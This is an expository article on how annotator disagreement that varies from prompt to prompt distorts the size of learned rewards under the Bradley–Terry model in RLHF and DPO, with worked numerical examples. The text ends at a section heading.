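# How prompt-dependent annotator disagreement distorts the size of learned rewards

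## How choices between answers become reward numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their responses. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from thousands of these choices to give any response a number, called its reward. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The size of the rewards matters as well as their order, because a wider gap between two responses trains the language model more strongly towards the better one.

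The size of the reward gap between two responses depends on how consistently people prefer one over the other. If nearly everyone prefers the same response, the reward model learns a wide gap, and if people split evenly, it learns none. This is reasonable as long as a split vote means the responses are about equally good. But people also split when a request is ambiguous or contested, or when they don't know enough to judge the answers. The learned gap is then too small for the real difference in quality, and the gaps on prompts where people agree easily are too large by comparison.

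RLHF became famous after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and it is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that process into training on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference training covers qualities that a program can't check, such as tone or how good a story is, and most of it still uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Some of the choices between answers now come from other language models instead of people. Lambert reports that academic studies find the two kinds of data comparable, though the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

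### From one vote to a reward margin

Developers collect comparisons because choosing between two answers is much less work than writing an ideal one. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) describes the conventional method, in which one annotator makes one either-or judgement on each pair.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to several language models. The prompt was a question about whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example for a reward model consists of a prompt x, a preferred response and a rejected one. It doesn't record how much better the preferred response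 was or how sure the annotator felt.

The Bradley–Terry model connects votes like this one to rewards. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its input is the reward margin, the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance that y₁ is preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The margin can also be calculated from annotators' choices. If a share p of them prefers y₁, the margin is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 88% agreement means a margin of 2.

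Training looks for rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each comparison the reward model incurs a loss of

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ).

Suppose the reward model currently gives the two South African answers equal rewards. The loss is then 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if Ramaphosa's answer leads by 1 and to 0.13 if it leads by 2, and it rises to 1.31 if Zuma's answer leads by 1. Training on this one vote alone would increase the margin forever, because the loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

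Votes on other comparisons limit how large the reward margin for any one comparison becomes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a given response is usually compared with only one other response, once, which is far too little data to estimate its reward separately. The reward model therefore has to work as a regression on features of the text, so that each estimate also draws on data from similar prompts and responses. If 73 of 100 similar comparisons favour one type of answer and 27 favour the other, the average loss is lowest at a margin of about 1. The 73% is a rate across a group of similar prompts and is rarely observed for any single prompt. If judgements in that group are unusually noisy, the noise affects every margin in it.

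The predicted votes depend only on differences between rewards within a prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to the South African question changes neither the margins nor the predicted votes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for any constant that depends on the prompt alone, and show that adding it also leaves the best language model for those rewards unchanged. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. Doubling both rewards within a prompt, however, does change the predictions. It turns a margin of 1 into 2 and raises the predicted share of votes for the higher-reward answer from 73% to 88%. The size of the margin therefore has a meaning in the model, and uneven noise can distort it.

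### Kinds of label

When several annotators judge the same pair, developers must choose how to turn their votes into a training label for the reward model. If three out of four prefer response A, a majority label records only that A won, while a soft label records the fraction who preferred it, 0.75. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority labels as the standard choice.

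The Bradley–Terry loss can also take a soft label s, the fraction of annotators who voted for A. The loss is then s times the loss for a vote for A, plus 1 − s times the loss for a vote for B. It is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals s, so three votes out of four for A give a margin of 1.1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express this disagreement only by shrinking the margin. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats s as an estimate of the true probability of preference. The estimate is rough, since with four annotators it can take only five values.

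Majority labels also change the size of rewards, but in the other direction. If each of three annotators independently has a 73% chance of preferring A, their majority picks A 82% of the time. A reward model trained on majority labels would learn a margin of about 1.5, instead of the 1 it would learn from individual votes. Majority labels are more reliable, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

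Some projects also ask annotators for preference strength, meaning how much better the preferred response is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with "slightly better" at −1 and 1 and no option for a tie. They kept the three judgements closest to each other and rounded their average to a whole number. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Such filtering removes some of the noisiest prompts before any reward model trains on them. Projects often discard preference strength too. Lambert describes early work that collected judgements on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss for training.

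Strong preferences don't imply agreement, since two annotators can each rate a different response as much better. Zhang and colleagues use the term "diverging preferences" only for pairs where annotators chose opposite responses, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. With more than two people, researchers usually average it over all pairs of people. Its weakness is that people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

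κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so by chance they would both say "abnormal" 13.5% of the time and both say "normal" 38.5% of the time, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

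Researchers often measure agreement on scales of preference strength with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between slight preferences for opposite answers. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89. They calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the pairs with large disagreements, so it measures agreement in the cleaned data and is a poor guide to how often people disagreed before the cleaning.

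The Bradley–Terry formula uses the share of people who prefer one particular response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Putting that figure into the formula would wrongly give a margin of about 1, because 72.6% is the chance that two people make the same choice. When most but not all people prefer one response, that chance is lower than the share who prefer it, since both people must choose the same response.

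| Share preferring the favoured response | Reward margin | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 52% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 61% |
| 88% | 2.0 | 79% |
| 98% | 3.9 | 96% |

If every pair of responses had split annotators in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of annotators chose the more popular response in each pair, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.6. Real pairs differ, and the average doesn't show which ones people found hard.

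Agreement can also be low because two answers are close in quality, in which case a small difference in reward is correct. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with one written by a person. Two samples from the same model are often about equally good. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish disagreement over similar answers from disagreement caused by a confusing question.

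### From rewards to a trained language model

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards responses with high scores. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong, since the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

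average reward − β × (KL divergence between the policy and its starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The training objective combines this penalty with the reward, so the size of the reward margin between two answers affects how far the policy moves toward the higher-reward one.

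Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact formula for the best policy under a given reward and solve it for the reward. The reward r(x, y) then equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for y and the starting model's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the remaining terms can go into the Bradley–Terry loss, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Both methods use the same rule to link votes to margins.

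### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues read through pairs of answers with diverging preferences in two datasets and sorted the reasons for the disagreement. Their examples illustrate three causes that affect the noise in rewards.

Annotators can disagree because a request is ambiguous. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair interpretations of the request, so the annotator's choice depends on which one they had in mind.

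Annotators also disagree because their tastes and values differ. For example, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that there are none, and the other listed some. Annotators who understand the question can still disagree about which answer is better, and more careful instructions would settle it only by telling them whose view to adopt.

Annotators also get questions they lack the expertise to judge. One prompt asked for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for listing prime numbers. The error is obvious to anyone who knows number theory, but other annotators have to go by how the answer sounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues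 tried to limit the problem by requiring annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming ones, while *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes building the annotator's knowledge into the Bradley–Terry model.

Annotators who lack expertise may guess, which moves the votes towards 50–50 and shrinks the margin. If most of them instead believe the same confidently stated mistake, the margin changes sign and the reward model learns to give the wrong answer a higher reward. The kind of extra noise discussed here can explain a smaller margin, but it cannot explain a reversed one.

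### One noise level for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula contains no term for any of these causes. Sun and colleagues state its assumptions. Each response has a fixed true reward. An annotator perceives that reward plus a personal error, and chooses whichever response seems better. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has the same standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a fixed spread, for all prompts and responses.

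Researchers have mostly relaxed this by letting people differ. In the models that Liu and colleagues survey, each annotator often has a reliability parameter, which in many cases stays fixed across contexts, even though the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary with the prompt instead:

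P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / q(x) ).

Here q(x) is the noise scale of prompt x, and a larger q(x) moves choices towards 50–50. Statisticians call noise that varies between prompts heteroskedastic. Suppose two prompts each have a true margin of 2 between their responses. 88% of annotators choose the better response if q(x) is 1, but only 73% do if q(x) is 2. In the second case, a standard reward model learns a margin of 1. A true margin of 1 with q(x) equal to 1 would produce the same split, so votes alone can't distinguish a smaller margin from more noise. Standard reward models and standard DPO set q(x) to 1 for every prompt, whether it is the number-theory question, the pet owner's question or the request for a president's name.

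## Mathematical analysis of noise and reward size

The formula with q(x) in it follows from the same account of choice as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An annotator's impression of a response is still its true reward plus a random error, but the noise scale now multiplies the error:

impression of yᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) + q(x) · εᵢ.

The errors ε₁ and ε₂ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a fixed spread. Economists call this a random-utility model, and Khorasani and colleagues use it to derive the choice probability. The annotator prefers y₁ if

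r(x, y₁) + q(x) · ε₁ > r(x, y₂) + q(x) · ε₂.

Moving the errors to one side and dividing by q(x), which is always positive, gives

ε₂ − ε₁ < ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / q(x).

The difference between two independent standard Gumbel errors follows the standard logistic distribution, and a standard logistic variable falls below t with probability σ(t). The probability of preferring y₁ is therefore σ of the right-hand side, which matches the formula.

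The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8 when q(x) is 1 and about 7.3 when q(x) is 4. A true margin of 2 is easy to see at the lower noise level but almost hidden by the noise at the higher one.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a noise scale of 1 among the assumptions that reduce a more general model with random rewards to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise scale to simulate more and less reliable annotators. If simulated annotators get a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the noise scale lowers this to 75%. Doubling it halves the ratio of reward margin to noise, which reduces the odds of a correct label from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1.

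### Why votes don't reveal the noise scale

The probabilities of either-or votes depend only on the standardised margin, which is the reward margin divided by the noise scale. Tripling both the rewards and the noise scale on a prompt would therefore leave every choice probability the same. Khorasani and colleagues point out that this scaling factor can differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so no vote can be used to compare the unit of reward on the South African question with the unit on the number-theory question.

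Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Votes don't identify rewards and noise scales. With 10,000 prompts, 10,000 factors could each take any positive value without changing the probability of any vote. More votes on a pair make the estimate of its standardised margin more precise but don't constrain the factor. Comparing more responses to the same prompt shows the relative sizes of their margins (one might be twice another), but only in that prompt's own unit.

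Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which each response has its own average reward and variance. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same constant does not change any preference probability. The constant cancels within each comparison, so the argument also works with a different constant for each prompt.

A noise scale q that was the same for every prompt would do little harm. If q were 2, for example, the reward model would learn half of every margin, and developers could correct this by doubling every reward. But if q varies between prompts, each prompt needs its own correction, which developers can't determine from the votes.

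The size of a learned reward depends on annotators' mistakes. Annotators who never made any would choose the better response 100% of the time whether it was slightly better or enormously better, so their votes would give only an ordering. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a version of this, in which error-free comparisons carry information only about order, while comparisons with logistic noise of a known scale also carry information about size. The paper adds that this extra information depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise. In effect, a reward margin is measured in units of annotator error, so margins are comparable between prompts only if those units are the same.

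Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response may not reveal the size of the quality difference, because "much better" could describe a large difference or a modest one that the annotator saw very clearly. Khorasani and colleagues tested what these labels predict in Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 dataset. They set aside one annotator's judgement on each pair and looked at cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the better response. The held-out judgement matched theirs 96% of the time when they stated weak preferences, and in all 2,065 held-out votes when they stated strong ones.

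That 100% is less impressive than it sounds because Wang and colleagues had already dropped pairs whose judgements lay more than two points apart, so a strong preference for one response couldn't appear next to a vote for the other. Even without this filtering, the test couldn't show whether a gap in quality was larger in itself or only relative to the noise, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge. Distinguishing the two requires additional assumptions or another kind of data, such as ratings of single responses against a fixed standard.

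### A worked example

A reward model that assumes q(x) = 1 learns the true margin divided by q(x). Three pairs of responses, with made-up but plausible numbers, illustrate this. In the first pair, the worse response contains a serious error that most people can spot. In the second, the error is equally serious, but only a specialist would notice it. In the third, the two responses are identical except for a small typo in the worse one.

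| Difference between the responses | True margin | Noise scale | Share choosing the better response | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error, fairly easy to spot | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Serious error, hard to spot | 2 | 4 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Trivial typo, obvious to everyone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 2 |

The typo has the same learned margin as the obvious serious error and four times the learned margin of the hidden one, although the hidden error actually matters four times as much as the typo. The learned ratio of the typo's margin to the hidden error's is therefore 16 times too large, and this factor is the ratio of their noise scales.

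Majority labels don't fix this. With three annotators per pair, the majority picks the better response 96% of the time for the obvious error or the typo and 68% of the time for the hidden error. The learned margins rise to 3.2 and 0.75 respectively, but the hidden error's margin is still less than a quarter of the typo's.

So far, the noise distorts only the size of the rewards. Dividing every margin on a prompt by the same positive number can't change which response has the higher reward, so the reward model in this example would still rank all three pairs correctly. If it could learn a separate reward for every response, and annotators differed only by random error, it would never rank a worse response above a better one.

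### When prompts share feature weights

Real reward models have too few comparisons per response for that. In the version of HelpSteer3 that Khorasani and colleagues used for training, 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts had only one pair of distinct responses. Reward models therefore rely on features shared between prompts, which can turn errors in the size of rewards into errors in their order.

Take a reward model with only two features, correctness and friendly tone, and one weight for each:

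r(x, y) = w₁ · correctness + w₂ · tone.

Suppose correctness is truly worth 2 and a friendly tone is worth 0.5. On the hard technical questions in the training data, the two responses differ only in correctness. Annotators struggle with these questions, so q(x) is 4, and 62% choose the correct response. On the everyday questions, the responses differ only in tone, which is easy to judge, so q(x) is 0.5, and 73% choose the friendlier response. The reward model learns a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 for correctness and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for tone.

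When this reward model compares a correct but curt response with a friendly but wrong one, it scores the friendly one higher by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, although the correct one should lead by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Most of the annotators who produced its training data would prefer the correct response in this direct comparison, including 59% on hard questions, where q(x) is 4, and 95% on easy questions, where q(x) is 0.5.

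The reversal depends on what the training data contain. If developers added an equal number of hard questions that pit a correct but curt answer against a friendly but wrong one, the best-fitting weights would be about 0.79 for correctness and 0.69 for tone. Correctness would again outweigh tone, but only slightly, when it should count for four times as much. A larger model could also learn a different weight for correctness on each kind of question. This would reproduce the votes more accurately, but correctness would still get a small weight on the questions where people find it hard to judge.

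Shared weights can cause ranking reversals even without any difference in noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up weighted features. Such a model can rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every annotator prefers. Because it uses a single set of weights for all comparisons, it fits those that affect the total loss most and can misrank a pair on which annotators are unanimous. Strong agreement on a pair therefore does not guarantee that the model will rank it correctly, though the result is an existence proof and does not indicate how often the problem occurs.

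### Mistakes, and the margin experts would give

A shrunken reward margin is an error only if the correct margin is larger, and the correct margin depends on why the annotators disagreed.

The simplest case is disagreement caused by a lack of expertise. Whether an algorithm is correct doesn't depend on whether the annotators can follow it. A panel of number theorists might prefer the correct answer 88% of the time, or 99%, and developers who hired less qualified annotators presumably wanted to know what such a panel would have said. The right reward margin is therefore the larger one implied by the panel's preferences, and the margin of 0.5 that the model learns from 62% agreement reflects a defect in the data.

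Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward by a scale that represents the annotator's expertise or rationality. This scale is the inverse of a noise scale, and it depends on the person instead of the prompt. It can be zero for annotators who guess, or negative for those who tend to prefer the worse response. They face the same identification problem, because their data alone can't distinguish expertise from reward, and they solve it by assuming that one part of the scale is known in advance.

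Scaling up a learned margin to correct for noise also scales up its standard error, even when the noise scale is known exactly. With 100 votes at 62% agreement, the learned margin is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.2. Multiplying by 4 recovers the correct margin of 2 but raises the standard error to about 0.8. For the same correct margin, 100 votes on a question with q(x) = 1 would give a standard error of 0.3. Matching that precision on the noisier question would take about 715 votes. If most annotators share a misconception, multiplying the margin also strengthens a wrong preference.

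### Ambiguous prompts and the questions inside them

Ambiguity is different because there may be no single true margin to restore. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. The paper argues that many, perhaps most, comparisons between responses ask for judgements that aren't basic. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer about etiquette on where the user lives. The paper introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which a change of context reverses the preferred response. In one, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay depends on whether the reader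 wants nutritional facts or economic effects.

Pitis and colleagues treat a prompt as an incomplete statement of what the user intends. Each possible intention z has its own margin between the two responses, and the margin for the prompt as written is the average:

margin(x) = Σ p(z | x) · margin(x, z),

where p(z | x) is the probability of that intention given the prompt. Go back to the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. Suppose 60% of annotators take it as a request to act out the command prompt and 40% as a request for an introduction, and suppose each group prefers the matching response by a margin of 3. The average margin is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. About 59% of votes go to the command prompt, so a standard reward model learns 0.37.

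Both numbers are small, as they should be on this view. The learned margin is somewhat too small, but the more serious problem is that it merges two strong preferences into a weak one. Treating the disagreement as noise and scaling the margin up to 3 would be right for 60% of users and badly wrong for the rest. It would be better to find out which question the user is asking. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in the margin is at most the error in predicting preferences once the intention is known plus the error in guessing the intention. Enlarging the margin on the ambiguous prompt does not reduce either error.

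### Divided values and the Borda count

Sometimes people understand the question, know the facts and still disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and everyone votes for their own favourite. The reward model learns a margin of 0.41 in favour of A, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, however strongly either side feels. If A's supporters barely care (a margin of 0.1) and B's supporters care a great deal (a margin of 10), the average person is better off with B by 3.94. If the strengths are swapped, the average person is better off with A by 5.96. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about even splits, where one vote per person can't show whether a population is indifferent or bitterly divided.

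Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what standard training does with such votes. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what the annotator took the question to mean, or which instructions applied. The reward model has to merge all these contexts into one number for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity named after an 18th-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of beating the other responses in a comparison:

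Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that, for a single prompt with unlimited votes and a separate reward for each response, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate. At the best fit, a small change to any one reward no longer improves the loss, which happens only when the reward model's average predicted chance of a win for each response equals the response's actual average win rate. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted chance of winning, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. They trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. They also note that training on majority labels leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests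 each response wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average reward if the random part of people's judgements has the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Noise that depends only on the prompt meets this condition, which confirms that it distorts the sizes of rewards without changing the order of responses when each response has its own reward.

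Learned rewards can rank responses in the wrong order when some responses to a prompt are harder to judge than others. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a value equal to their number. Each option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, so its average value was still its number. Option 0.9 is therefore better on average than option 0.79, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons, while option 0.79 wins about 89%. The trained model's rewards closely followed the Borda count, which scores options by how often they win, and were too low for the uncertain options.

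Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For low-income students, the information may decide whether they can afford college. If the richer 80% lose 1 unit from seeing it and the other 20% gain 10, showing it is better by 1.2 on average. But 80% of the votes go against showing it, so the reward model scores leaving it out 1.39 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

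Random variation in each person's votes only partly reveals how strongly they feel, even though someone who cares a lot votes more consistently. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study populations in which each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1. They describe standard training as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's votes. Total votes would measure total benefit if the probability of a vote rose linearly with strength of preference. But the logistic curve flattens out, so people with very strong preferences count for hardly more than people with fairly strong ones.

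When each person contributes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues show that every training method does badly on some population. The best achievable average reward there exceeds the method's result by a factor of at least

(1 / 2q) · (1 + e^(−1/q)) / (1 − e^(−1/q)),

with their noise parameter converted to q. The factor is 1.08 when q is 1 and 2.5 when q is 0.2, so the guarantee gets worse as people become less noisy. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, and noisy judgements stay in that region, where vote shares still follow the strength of people's preferences.

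*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which the noise scale, q, determines the order of two responses to a single prompt. Half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first. With q = 1, the first response wins 53.6% of its comparisons and the second wins 51.1%, so standard training ranks the first higher. With q = 2 and the same rewards, the figures are 52.0% and 53.4%, so the second ranks higher. In this example, more noise happens to put the better response first.

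The same paper argues that Borda counts favour mediocre compromises. In its example, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries get the highest Borda count, even though long and short ones have higher average rewards. But by the example's numbers, medium wins only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so the reward model scores it about 0.01 higher.

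In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, Shirali and colleagues also found that the Borda count put a lukewarm answer first, while average reward favoured "not at all likely". They had to use a choice model similar to Bradley–Terry to estimate how strongly each political group felt, so the result shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic data, but not which answer would satisfy people most.

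### Proper caution or distortion

Some researchers think a reward model should produce only a small margin on a divided prompt. Zhang and colleagues write that when preferences diverge, the model should ideally report a tie or give its favoured response a small lead. Most of the disagreements they examined came from taste or from underspecified requests, so a wide margin would impose one group's preference on everyone. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) goes further and proposes that a language model's responses should mirror the split in people's preferences. Under that proposal, the learned margin of 0.41 for a 60–40 division is exactly right, because the logistic function converts it to 60%. Multiplying the margin by 4 would change the target to 84–16.

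Fang and colleagues make the opposing complaint, that the margin combines how good a response is with how much people differ about it. They want a separate number for each, so that "slightly better, everyone agrees" and "much better, but people are split" no longer look the same. Shirali and colleagues object because they want a single language model to maximise average reward across groups of people, and a margin that reflects vote shares can be too large or too small for that purpose, as in the Pell Grant example. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives the same order for every set of rewards consistent with their choices.

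Some researchers question whether averages are the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone 2 units of benefit with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits, is higher for the response that treats everyone the same. Shirali and colleagues' proof excludes this rule, while Halpern and colleagues consider it a legitimate choice if developers collect enough information to apply it. Siththaranjan and colleagues are also uneasy about averages, because catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. So even if developers knew exactly how strongly everybody feels about a question of values, someone would still have to decide how much a strong preference should count against a widely shared one to settle the right margin.

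The case for small margins is convincing for ambiguous and contested prompts, but it doesn't justify giving a trivial difference a large margin just because it is easy to see, as with the typo in the worked example, which has a margin of 2. When prompts share weights, a low weight for correctness learned from hard questions also reduces the margin on new questions where nearly everyone would prefer the correct answer.

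Correcting the margins without knowing why people disagreed would also be risky. A 62–38 vote could come from annotators who can't follow a proof, from two readings of a vague request, or from a lasting disagreement about how to treat animals. The learned margin is 0.5 in all three cases. Multiplying it by 4 would recover the experts' verdict on the proof, but it would also give the animal question the margin expected if 88% of people agreed.

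## Mathematical analysis of what policy training does with reward size

Some training methods use the size of the reward margin, while others use only the order of the responses. A margin of the wrong size does harm only in methods that use the size. In the worked example, the learned margin was 2 for an obvious serious error, 0.5 for an equally serious error that only a specialist would notice, and 2 for a trivial typo.

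### One KL penalty becomes many

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the starting model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

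odds of y₁ over y₂ after training = odds before training × exp( reward margin / β ).

Suppose β is 0.5 and the two responses start out equally likely. A learned margin of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁴, or about 55, which gives it a probability of 98%. A learned margin of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which gives 73%. The trained model therefore makes the typo 2% of the time and the specialist's error 27% of the time. With the true margins, these two error rates would be swapped.

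The gap matters even more for good responses that the starting model rarely writes. If the starting model writes the better response 1% of the time, training raises that to 36% with a margin of 2 and to 2.7% with a margin of 0.5.

Since the learned margin is the true margin divided by q(x), the exponent is the true margin divided by β·q(x). Training on the learned rewards therefore has the same effect as training on the true rewards with a KL penalty of β·q(x). In the example, the effective penalty is 2 for the hidden error and 0.125 for the typo, although the developers chose 0.5 for both. Lowering β to 0.125 would bring the hidden error's penalty back to 0.5, but the typo's would fall to 0.03.

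The model also changes more on the typo than on the hidden error, although the typo matters less. When both responses start out equally likely, the KL divergence is 0.60 for the typo and 0.11 for the hidden error. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real language model shares its parameters between prompts. If two prompts pull those parameters in opposite directions, the one with the larger learned margins has more influence on the result.

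*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proposes penalising uncertain reward estimates on purpose. Its analysis finds that this makes the policy less likely to end up worse than the starting model, though ignoring the uncertainty may earn more reward when the estimates are accurate. But annotators can disagree even when the reward estimate is precise, and then caution does not justify a stronger penalty on noisy prompts. If 10,000 annotators split 62–38, the standard error of the learned margin is only about 0.02, but the effective penalty is still four times too high for the hidden error, and collecting more votes would not remove it.

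### Why DPO has the same problem

DPO builds this exact solution into its loss and fits the margins to the votes directly. A margin of m means training has multiplied the odds by exp(m / β).

The fit comes from a balance between opposing votes. Each vote raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a force proportional to σ(−m), where m is the current margin in favour of the preferred response. If 62% of votes favour A and 38% favour B, the forces cancel when

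0.62 · σ(−m) = 0.38 · σ(m),

which gives m = 0.5. With β at 0.5, the odds have then changed by a factor of 2.7, so A has a probability of 73% from an even start. If 88% of votes favour A, the balance is at m = 2 and A reaches 98%. These are the same probabilities as before. In practice the balance arises across groups of similar prompts, as it does in a reward model.

Developers who train a separate reward model can inspect and rescale its rewards before training the policy. DPO has no such stage, so any correction has to go into the loss, where Khorasani and colleagues put their learned scale for each prompt.

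### Small margins slow learning down

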